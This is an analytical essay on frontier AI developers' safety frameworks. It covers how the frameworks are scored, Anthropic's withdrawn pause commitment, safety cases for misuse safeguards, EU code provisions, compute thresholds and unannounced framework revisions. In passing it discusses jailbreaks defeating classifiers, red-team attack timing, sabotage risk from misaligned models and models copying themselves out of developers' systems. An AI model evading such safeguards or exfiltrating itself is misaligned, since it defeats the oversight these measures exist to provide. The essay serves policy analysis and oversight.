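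Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, which suggests that much of the shortfall from 100 per cent reflects what companies have chosen to adopt. The rest is harder to interpret, because some of the practices that Stelling and colleagues looked for may not yet exist for AI.

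Companies lost marks throughout for discretionary wording. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will", on the grounds that a framework should settle what a company will do before the danger appears, while others can still examine the plan. For example, only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify their safeguards against misuse. Both left its use to their own discretion, and both scored 25 per cent. Google DeepMind once wrote that red-teaming and new threat models "will" update its safety cases. It later changed this to say that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and its score for monitoring its safeguards fell.

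Companies also lost marks for promising a result without saying how they would achieve it. Anthropic described its second-level safeguards against misuse in detail but its third-level ones only as high-level outcomes, and it scored 50 per cent for how precisely it had defined them. But Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that favoured measures specified in advance, so a framework that relied on results was bound to lose marks. The study is therefore weak evidence that naming methods is better. The scores are better evidence for a narrower claim, that someone who reads these documents carefully still cannot predict what most of the companies will do.

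Companies named methods most fully where other industries had already worked them out. Amazon scored highest for measures against theft of model weights, at 74 per cent, while no company scored above 40 per cent for measures against misuse. Developers can take established protocols for protecting weights from decades of work on computer security, but nobody has an equally settled list of methods for preventing jailbreaks or stopping a chatbot from helping a terrorist.

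The study has other limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents, and companies don't always follow their documents. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A careful company with a short framework could therefore score lower than a careless one with a long framework. They also checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set far too high. They had to judge whether a framework "partially" or "moderately" addressed each criterion, a difference worth 25 percentage points. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

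Other rating projects reach different results when they look beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, largely because Meta made more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind used more discretionary phrasing. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The two rankings are compatible, because a company can do a good deal for safety while promising very little, but outsiders then have little assurance that it will continue.

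### The dropped promise to pause

The angriest dispute about a safety framework so far concerned a fairly specific promise. In version 1.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic committed in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. It said it expected the third-level requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's work on the subject, described the company as adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

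Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards and published its reasons, mainly that a pause by one company could let the least careful developers set the pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected the objections. He argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for anyone to trust the company or for companies and governments to coordinate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time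 when governments might have considered stricter rules.

The main reply is that the policy was always open to revision. Version 1.0 included a procedure for changing it with the board's approval, and Anthropic said from the start that it would update the document as it learned more. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After version 3.0 he maintained that he had been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Bowman, who wrote the LeCun test, also defended the change, saying that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

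Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded more. He said no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was, but that in 2023 and 2024 much of the text and many of his colleagues had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism, and he counted himself among those who had acted poorly. Thomas also said staff had begun discussing something like the new policy by January 2025. Anthropic's May 2025 version, published four months later, still promised to keep risks at acceptable levels. The discussion did not mean Anthropic had decided to change the policy, but outsiders reading the May version could not have known about it.

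The critics have the better argument about what a reader in 2023 could reasonably expect from Anthropic's power to amend the policy, though Anthropic is right that it had reserved that power. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level. It foresaw a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The broader exception in version 2.0 still required a competitor to have passed a threshold or to be about to. Anthropic did not claim to be in either situation, and it changed the rule in advance instead of invoking an exception. Even in version 3.4, it writes that the scenario it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones take the lead, "has not yet arisen".

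The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to face consequences for having promised it. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. GovAI's analysts, who had doubted that the company would ever pause, also prefer an honest withdrawal to a commitment it would not have followed.

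### Vague wording and the power to rewrite

Critics of versions 2.0 and 3.0 made different complaints. Some applied the LeCun test to the security standard and objected that its wording was vague, while others accused Anthropic of breaking its promise to pause and objected that the company could rewrite its own rules. Naming methods is a good remedy for vague wording, but it doesn't stop a company from rewriting its rules.

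As Hubinger had pointed out, the commitment to pause was one of the clearest sentences in the policy, but Anthropic still removed it. The company had earlier dropped another clear commitment, made in version 1.0, to define its tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It withdrew that commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. The explanation may well be right, but the commitment set a specific deadline and still lasted only until the company decided that it no longer made sense.

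The same would have happened to a list of methods. If Anthropic had promised to run a named classifier, keep its logs for 30 days and pause if it stopped doing either, the board could have deleted all three promises at one meeting. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give the public any advance notice.

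Named methods do make a retreat easier to see. A company that has promised "acceptable" risk can relax its standards for years without changing a word, while one that has promised 30 days of logs must either break the rule or edit it. When Anthropic gave up its tripwires, the fixed abilities that could have halted development, Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* of a related worry, a "frog-boiling" effect in which the danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The removal of the promise to pause was noticed, however. Mowshowitz notes that almost all the mainstream coverage presented it as a retreat from the company's core safety promises, which is roughly the visible failure that Bowman's test allows for. Such publicity can hurt a company that retreats, but it cannot keep the safeguard in place.

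To prevent a company from rewriting its commitments, someone outside it would need a say in amendments. The law could require a regulator's approval, or a contract could require the consent of an outside body. Such a restriction is much riskier for a list of methods than for a broad aim, because it would also hold the company to a classifier that attackers had learned to defeat. Without the restriction, a company that names its methods will have good reasons to amend its policy often, and a weaker promise can more easily go unnoticed among the routine updates.

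## The case for a fixed promise with a replaceable list of methods under it

A developer can set different amendment rules for different parts of a safety commitment. It could make a promise about results hard to change, for example by requiring an outside body's consent, and keep the power to change its methods within a day. The upper layer of such a commitment states a property that must stay true, and the lower layer is a dated list of the methods the developer now uses. The developer also publishes an argument that these methods are enough to keep the property true.

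For the model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the fixed promise could be that the model won't make any individual or small team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The list under it might read: "As of 1 December 2026, we run classifier C on every request and answer, keep the logs for 30 days, and pay outsiders who find jailbreaks." The argument linking the list to the promise would explain why a novice would probably give up before getting past C. An inspector can check the list without judging whether the promise is kept. If the list turns out to be inadequate, the promise still binds the developer.

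### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers already write documents with this structure, called safety cases. They start with a broad claim, such as that a reactor is acceptably safe to operate, and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They then explain why the smaller claims together establish the broad one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They criticise one AI framework for going straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A test result can't establish that claim until someone explains why the test resembles the attacks that matter.

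Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through the argument for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer guards it with classifiers, training to refuse dangerous requests, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for jailbreaks. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk from a given class of harms by more than a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

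1. The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known pathway.
2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the help novices get along that pathway will not push the risk above T.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place, or improve them, for as long as the assistant is available.

The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from a paid red team. Each member tries to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get through and how long it takes. A simple model then converts time into risk. The expected harm per year is

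*R* = *a* × *D* × *P*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *P* is the average chance of success, given how long different novices are willing to keep trying. The risk that the assistant adds is *R* with the assistant minus *R* without it.

Safeguards lower *P* by making attempts take longer. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and could get ten a day from an unguarded model, which would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then.

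### Replacing the classifier

Suppose the developer now wants to replace classifier C with D. The top claim and the threshold stay the same. So does the first supporting claim, because it concerns what the model can do, which a new classifier doesn't change. The developer can also keep its set of harmful requests and its estimates of how many novices will try and for how long. But the red-team results apply only to C, so before the swap the developer has to have the red team test D, recalculate the risk and confirm that it is still below T.

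Retraining the main model would take more work, because the new model might be dangerous in ways the old one was not, so the developer would have to establish the first claim again. A safety case therefore helps the developer see which evidence each kind of change invalidates. This is roughly like the second condition for an invariant, which requires a programmer to check each kind of permitted step separately.

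Clymer and colleagues also plan for changes the developer does not make. Their red team keeps working after release and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on the dark web, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

A promise can hold at all times even if the developer needs a month to respond to a problem. Clymer and colleagues require that the risk be below T today and that it stay below T for the next month even if every safeguard suddenly stops working. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, a jailbreak that completely opened the model took three months to push the risk over the threshold, because novices needed time to use what they learned. The developer maintains a stronger condition than the one it promised, so the promise stays true while it responds. The programmer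 used the same idea to repair the ledger earlier, by counting money in transit.

This works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to a harm that someone could cause quickly, and that such a case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause the harm. They also assume that a novice gains little from asking more questions in a day. Someone who had saved up questions could ask them all in the hour between switching off C and switching on D, so the developer should switch on D before switching off C.

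They describe their risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the only evidence they list for several claims is "expert assessment". A real developer would also have to choose a number for T, which the companies that SaferAI scored had not done.

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to safety cases for AI. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the work on AI safety cases argues only that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

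The misuse example addresses about half of this objection. Its developer keeps testing after release, but the case begins with a model that is already dangerous. A fuller case would also cover whether the developer could have kept some of the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The list of methods under the promise would then include training decisions as well as classifiers.

### What "equally or more robust" promises

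Anthropic's current policy includes both an intended result and methods for achieving it, but the company commits mainly to the methods. For weapons that novices could make, Anthropic says only that it expects to achieve the result, while its non-regression clause promises "equally or more robust measures over time". The clause covers classifiers, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls, so readers can't tell what Anthropic has promised without working out what "robust" means.

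Suppose experts needed 1,000 hours to defeat classifier C when the developer made its promise. A year later, attackers have automated tools, and the same experts need only 100 hours to defeat C, which has not changed. The developer has also built classifier D with the new tools in mind. D takes 800 hours to defeat with the original attacks and 400 with the current ones. Whether the developer may keep C or switch to D depends on how it measures robustness.

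| What the clause requires | Keeping C | Switching to D |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 hours against the original attacks | Complies | Breach |
| At least as many hours as C against current attacks | Complies | Complies |
| At least 1,000 hours against current attacks | Breach | Breach |

If only the original attacks count, the developer has to keep C, even though D would withstand current attacks four times as long. If the standard is C's performance on current attacks, the developer can switch to D, but it can also do nothing and truthfully report that its safeguards are as robust as ever. Only a requirement of 1,000 hours against current attacks would force the developer to find something better than either classifier or to restrict access.

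Anthropic does not say exactly which attacks count, but its refusal to make guarantees about "continually adaptive attackers" suggests that it does not intend the most demanding version.

The number of successful attackers can rise by a larger factor than the time needed for an attack falls. Suppose 200 people a year would like to misuse the model, and assume, generously, that they work as fast as the experts. If an attack takes 1,000 hours and one in 200 would persist that long, one person a year succeeds. If the new tools cut the time to 100 hours and one in ten would persist that long, 20 succeed. A tenfold drop in time has produced a 20-fold rise in successful attackers, with the same classifier in place. If one of them then posts a working jailbreak online, the other 180 people can use it with little effort.

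Risk can rise even when a safeguard works as well as before, because a more capable model gives more to anyone who gets past it. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It recommends that the industry hold such models to a higher standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. In its own plan, Anthropic commits to covering a wider range of uses with protections "at least as strong as" those for the novice threshold, and to advising policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. The minimum strength of its safeguards is therefore the same at both thresholds, although the attackers at the higher one are more capable and the weapons are worse.

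The words "over time" don't specify whether the baseline is fixed or rises with each improvement. Suppose the developer installs a classifier that takes 3,000 hours to defeat, finds that it blocks too many biology students, and wants to replace it with one that takes 1,500. A fixed baseline of 1,000 hours allows this, but a rising baseline forbids it. A developer that can never return to a weaker safeguard will hesitate to try one that might have serious drawbacks. A fixed baseline therefore seems better, as long as the developer tests its safeguards against current attacks.

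Non-regression clauses are still useful in the list of methods, where they prevent the developer from switching to a cheaper, weaker classifier. They can't replace the promise, because they limit what the developer does but don't account for what attackers do.

### Equivalent methods in the European code

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a two-layer commitment. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its security appendix pairs each objective with a method. For instance, companies encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security to prevent unauthorised access, and they keep a register of the devices and places that hold the weights so that they can track every copy.

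A company may replace a listed method with alternatives that "achieve the respective mitigation objectives", but it must justify the substitution in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. It does not have to show how the alternative compares with the listed method. How strict the requirement is depends on the objective. Some objectives are strict, such as "prevention of unauthorised copying". Others require only "reduction of the risk" of something, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The listed method for reducing that risk is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model. A much weaker barrier would also reduce the risk a little, although the company's security as a whole would still have to protect against the attackers it has said it will guard against.

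The phrase "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" also appears in one of the chapter's recitals, the introductory statements that guide how people read the rules. According to that recital, developers who achieve such outcomes more efficiently by other means deserve recognition, and others should consider adopting their methods, but the recital does not exempt anyone from a requirement.

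For misuse, companies must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the chapter doesn't list required methods. It mentions filters on inputs and outputs only as an example. SaferAI found the same difference between security and misuse in the companies' own frameworks.

The chapter's provisions on "similarly safe or safer" models look like a non-regression clause, but they compare models, and their purpose is to spare companies repeated work. A company compares a new model with an older "safe reference model", one type of risk at a time. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

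- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk materially.

The company may then skip some duties, such as having independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk.

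These provisions handle attackers who get better over time more effectively than a simple non-regression clause does. The company can use the older model as a reference only while there are no reasonable grounds to believe that model's risks are unacceptable. If attackers' new tools made the older model too dangerous, the company could no longer defend the new model by showing that it was no worse than the old one. It would have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. Novices took only three months to push the risk over the threshold in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, although the company would still have to keep the risk acceptable during the six months.

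The starting point for the comparisons is weaker, because a company can use a model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 as a reference, even if that model never went through the full assessment.

### From principles to rules

How detailed the list should be depends partly on how well people understand the methods. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off for regulators between specific rules and broad principles, much like the one between methods and results. They add that principles leave companies less certain of what to do. They recommend starting mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and adding rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise.

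Some requirements can be made specific sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already specify what kinds of information developers should report. For misuse, they think standards should set an objective, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks, and let developers choose how to meet it. Much of the work on training models to refuse harmful requests had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. By 2024, research suggested that intervening directly in a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older technique would have given developers less reason to explore the newer one.

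Anthropic also hopes that its recommendations for the industry will become more specific over time, although the requirements in its own policy have so far become more general. Feakins and colleagues would resist part of this shift towards specific rules. They object to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed standards, because each argument has to fit a particular system and its setting. The two views are compatible if the rules cover only mature methods, such as encrypting weights, and developers still have to argue that those methods are enough.

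Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safeguards, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They admit that this could favour either principles or rules, because companies might interpret a principle to suit themselves but might also game a rule. Schuett and colleagues therefore want principles to come with close supervision, perhaps including regulators who work permanently in developers' offices.

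A company that writes its own framework can adopt the principles without the supervision. The dated list then matters more, because it gives outsiders at least something definite to check.

### When the two layers disagree

One objection to having two layers is that they can conflict, and the developer can then appeal to whichever one suits it. Suppose researchers publish a way to defeat classifier C in minutes. The developer still runs C on every request, as the list requires, and its lawyers argue that it has done everything it said it would. Or suppose the developer stops keeping the logs the list requires and claims that the promise still holds without them.

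The European code addresses this by having every measure read in light of the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. That defeats the lawyers' argument in the first example but could help the developer in the second, since it can always claim that its new practice serves the purpose equally well. A stricter rule would make both the promise and the list binding. The developer would have to follow the list until it published a change, and following the list would not excuse breaking the promise. To avoid delaying urgent improvements, the rule could let the developer add a safeguard immediately and explain it within a few days.

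When the promise and the list of methods are both binding, meeting one but not the other gives the developer useful information. If the developer has done everything on the list and novices are still getting help that the promise rules out, the argument that the methods were sufficient must be wrong, and the developer has to find the mistake.

The other main objection is that the list can become outdated without anyone noticing. Staff who believe the promise still holds have little reason to revisit the methods, and readers may assume the list is current. Safety engineers know this problem well. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever the developer has already decided.

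Software can catch some stale entries. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a "living" safety case made of machine-readable records. Each record states a property, the method used to measure it, the result and the test conditions, and includes a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the component tested. If the developer replaces C with D, the fingerprint no longer matches, and an automatic check can block the release until someone tests D. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype and one case study of a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. The system may be much harder to apply to everything a large developer runs.

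Zhao also gives a practical reason for having layers. If a release policy spells out every low-level test, someone has to rewrite it whenever a test changes. Zhao instead proposes a policy that requires the system to be "truthful", with a separate rule that defines truthfulness by the accuracy of the data and the quality of the retrieval. This is easier to maintain, but someone could weaken the definition without changing the policy's wording. A developer with a two-layer commitment would therefore need to publish changes to the lower layer as prominently as changes to the promise.

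Fingerprints also miss changes in the outside world. In the worked example, classifier C has not changed, so its fingerprint still matches a record of 1,000 hours, although attackers now need only 100. Such a record needs an expiry date or a condition that cancels it. The European code requires companies to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a risk "would no longer hold", and to update the report if one of them occurs. For C, the condition might be that someone finds an attack that works in under 500 hours.

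The European code could become outdated too. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between. A review every two years may be enough for rules on encrypting weights, but it would be far too slow for a classifier that attackers learn to defeat ten times faster within a year. Methods of that kind therefore belong in a list that the developer can revise on its own.

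## How commitments go out of date and what changes when they are revised

A two-layer commitment makes sense only if the promise outlasts the methods beneath it. Anthropic dropped some methods in version 2.0 of its policy, which suggests that the promise would outlast them. But Anthropic has since rewritten its descriptions of dangerous abilities too, and both Anthropic and other developers have often revised their frameworks without telling readers which commitments they changed.

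### Fixed compute thresholds

Some laws regulate AI models based on how much computation the developer used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Training compute is only a stand-in for danger, but it tends to rise with a model's abilities and is much easier to measure.

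The stand-in gets worse as developers train larger models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They expected the total computing power devoted to AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

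They also tried a relative threshold, which would cover new models within a factor of ten of the largest one to date. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
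| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the last counts only new models, so comparing 165 with 15 overstates the contrast. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives about 22 new models above 10²⁵ in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models per year therefore roughly doubles under the fixed threshold and stays level under the relative one.

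These counts include models whether or not a law would cover them. The EU, for instance, would not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China. Kumar and Manning also took the 10²⁶ figure from the AI Diffusion Framework, an American rule of January 2025, rather than from SB 53.

Kumar and Manning's method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 to within its 90 per cent intervals, but they had fitted it to data that included those years. Newer data is a fairer test, and the forecast for 10²⁵ has held up so far. Their median forecasts were 23 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, which implies about 34 by mid-2025. By then Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified 33, plus 22 that it could not rule out. However, Kumar and Manning already knew of about 30 such models when they published in April, so this comparison tests only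 a few months of the forecast. For 10²⁶, Epoch AI estimates that two models exceed the threshold, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its low and high scenarios give about 10 and 80. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months, which is consistent with both forecasts.

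Counting the models above a compute threshold is harder than the threshold's precision suggests. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and gives no figure for eight. Its estimates of training compute from test scores are typically off by a factor of about 2.2. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ likely, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model crossed California's threshold. Anthropic could tell them, and an inspector with access to its records could check. Supporters of named methods are right that a number is easy to verify, but only for someone with that access.

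A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and having a model do far more computation when it answers. The EU's threshold doesn't count computation after training. *Beyond Training* concludes that such thresholds are still useful as a first screen, which seems fair.

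### Moving the line

A threshold set relative to the largest model's training compute would keep a regulator's workload steady, but not the level of danger. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A developer that then trained a new model with GPT-4's compute would have been exempt, even though better algorithms would probably have made it more capable than GPT-4.

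Kumar and Manning recognise this problem and say the choice depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. In the weapons example, the absolute amount seems more relevant, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so after a rival trains a larger model. Relative position may matter more for a risk such as one country gaining a decisive lead.

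A regulator could instead keep a fixed number and raise it from time to time. The European Commission can do this without new legislation, but it has been slow to act. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is risky. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, and in September the threshold was still 10²⁵.

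The choice of threshold has commercial consequences. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train Mistral Large 2. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would release both models from the presumption. A government might ask for this change because the old threshold no longer identifies the riskiest models, or because it wants to help a local company, and the amendment would look the same in either case.

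### Rewording the automated-research threshold

A description of a dangerous ability ought to age better than a number, because it refers to the danger itself. A good test of this is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which describes AI systems that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The threshold is not itself a promise, but promises depend on it. Anthropic intends it to match the definition of a "highly capable" model, and the company's duty to delay when it is clearly ahead of competitors applies only to highly capable models.

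The threshold had become harder to apply before Anthropic rewrote it. In March 2025, the company had split it into two levels, and the lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling the level out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

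The description stayed the same as models improved. When models were very bad at a junior researcher's job, almost any realistic task could show that. Once they could do much of the job, someone had to decide how much the parts they still couldn't do mattered, and the description included no guidance on how to decide.

Anthropic came to rely less on judging whether a model had reached the policy's threshold, which had become too hard to assess, and more on a procedural commitment to write reports. The policy required a written case for any model that reached the threshold, explaining the risks from misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below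 the threshold.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old levels. One way for a model to meet the new threshold was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or only doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers work twice as fast but have the same computers for their experiments, the rate of progress may increase by much less. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress, which is normally the harder condition to meet.

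Anthropic changed the threshold again on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the ordinary rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

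The ordinary rate no longer refers to 2018–2024. Progress must now be double each of two rates, the one Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In the policy's example, effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold per year, so doubling the rate means two years of growth in one, an 81-fold gain. To extend the example, if the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI had been 12-fold per year, the threshold would be a 144-fold gain, because progress must be double the higher rate as well.

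The new wording is more careful than February's but requires more judgement. Once AI contributes to most research, nobody can observe how fast the field would be moving without it, so Anthropic would have to estimate that speed. It would also have to separate the effect of automation from the effects of extra staff and computing power. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

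Anthropic revised another description of a dangerous ability in 2026. In version 3.3, it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The EU's number has not changed since 2023, although it fits its purpose less well each year, so the age of a wording is a poor guide to whether it still works well.

### How often companies announce what they change

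Frequent rewriting would do less harm if readers could follow the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often they can, using every public version of the twelve companies' safety frameworks and each company's own account of its revisions. Seven of the companies had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including newly added ones, across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

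The study treats any statement of what the company will do as a commitment, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment now appears only in another document or in a section of recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

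Zhu called a change material if it altered any of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- when it applies
- who has to act
- how firmly it binds the company
- what the company has to disclose
- what the company has to do after a given result

Zhu did not count new wording as a material change if the commitment remained as strong. Zhu did count it as a material change when a company dropped an item from a list that began with "including", because the list had defined what the commitment covered. If the list began with "for example", Zhu treated the items as illustrations.

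Zhu's counts, summed over all twelve revisions, show that companies materially changed or removed about 57 per cent of their existing commitments. The share varied widely between revisions. xAI changed one of 42 commitments when it replaced a ten-day-old draft, while Anthropic changed 60 of 69 in version 3.0.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions had such an account, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes.

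| Status | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and listed the change |
| Partially announced | 134 | Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve, and reported only that it was "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | 118 | OpenAI reduced a commitment to enable outside research and government access to a discretionary clause, and left this out of its twelve-item changelog |

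Companies failed to identify 252 of the 392 changes (64 per cent) if partial announcements count as silent, or 30 per cent if only the last row counts.

Both figures leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. If its changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71 per cent. The figures also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published redlines, copies of the text that mark every edit. Including those revisions would lower the rate.

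Some of the silent changes were important. Anthropic faced public anger in February 2026 for dropping its promise to pause, but Zhu found that it had already weakened the promise in October 2024. In version 2.0, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the third-level safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of that revision. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the plans for auditing its security that had been in version 2.0. A more general statement about testing and reviewing security controls appeared in a separate compliance document, but Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect it to the removed plans.

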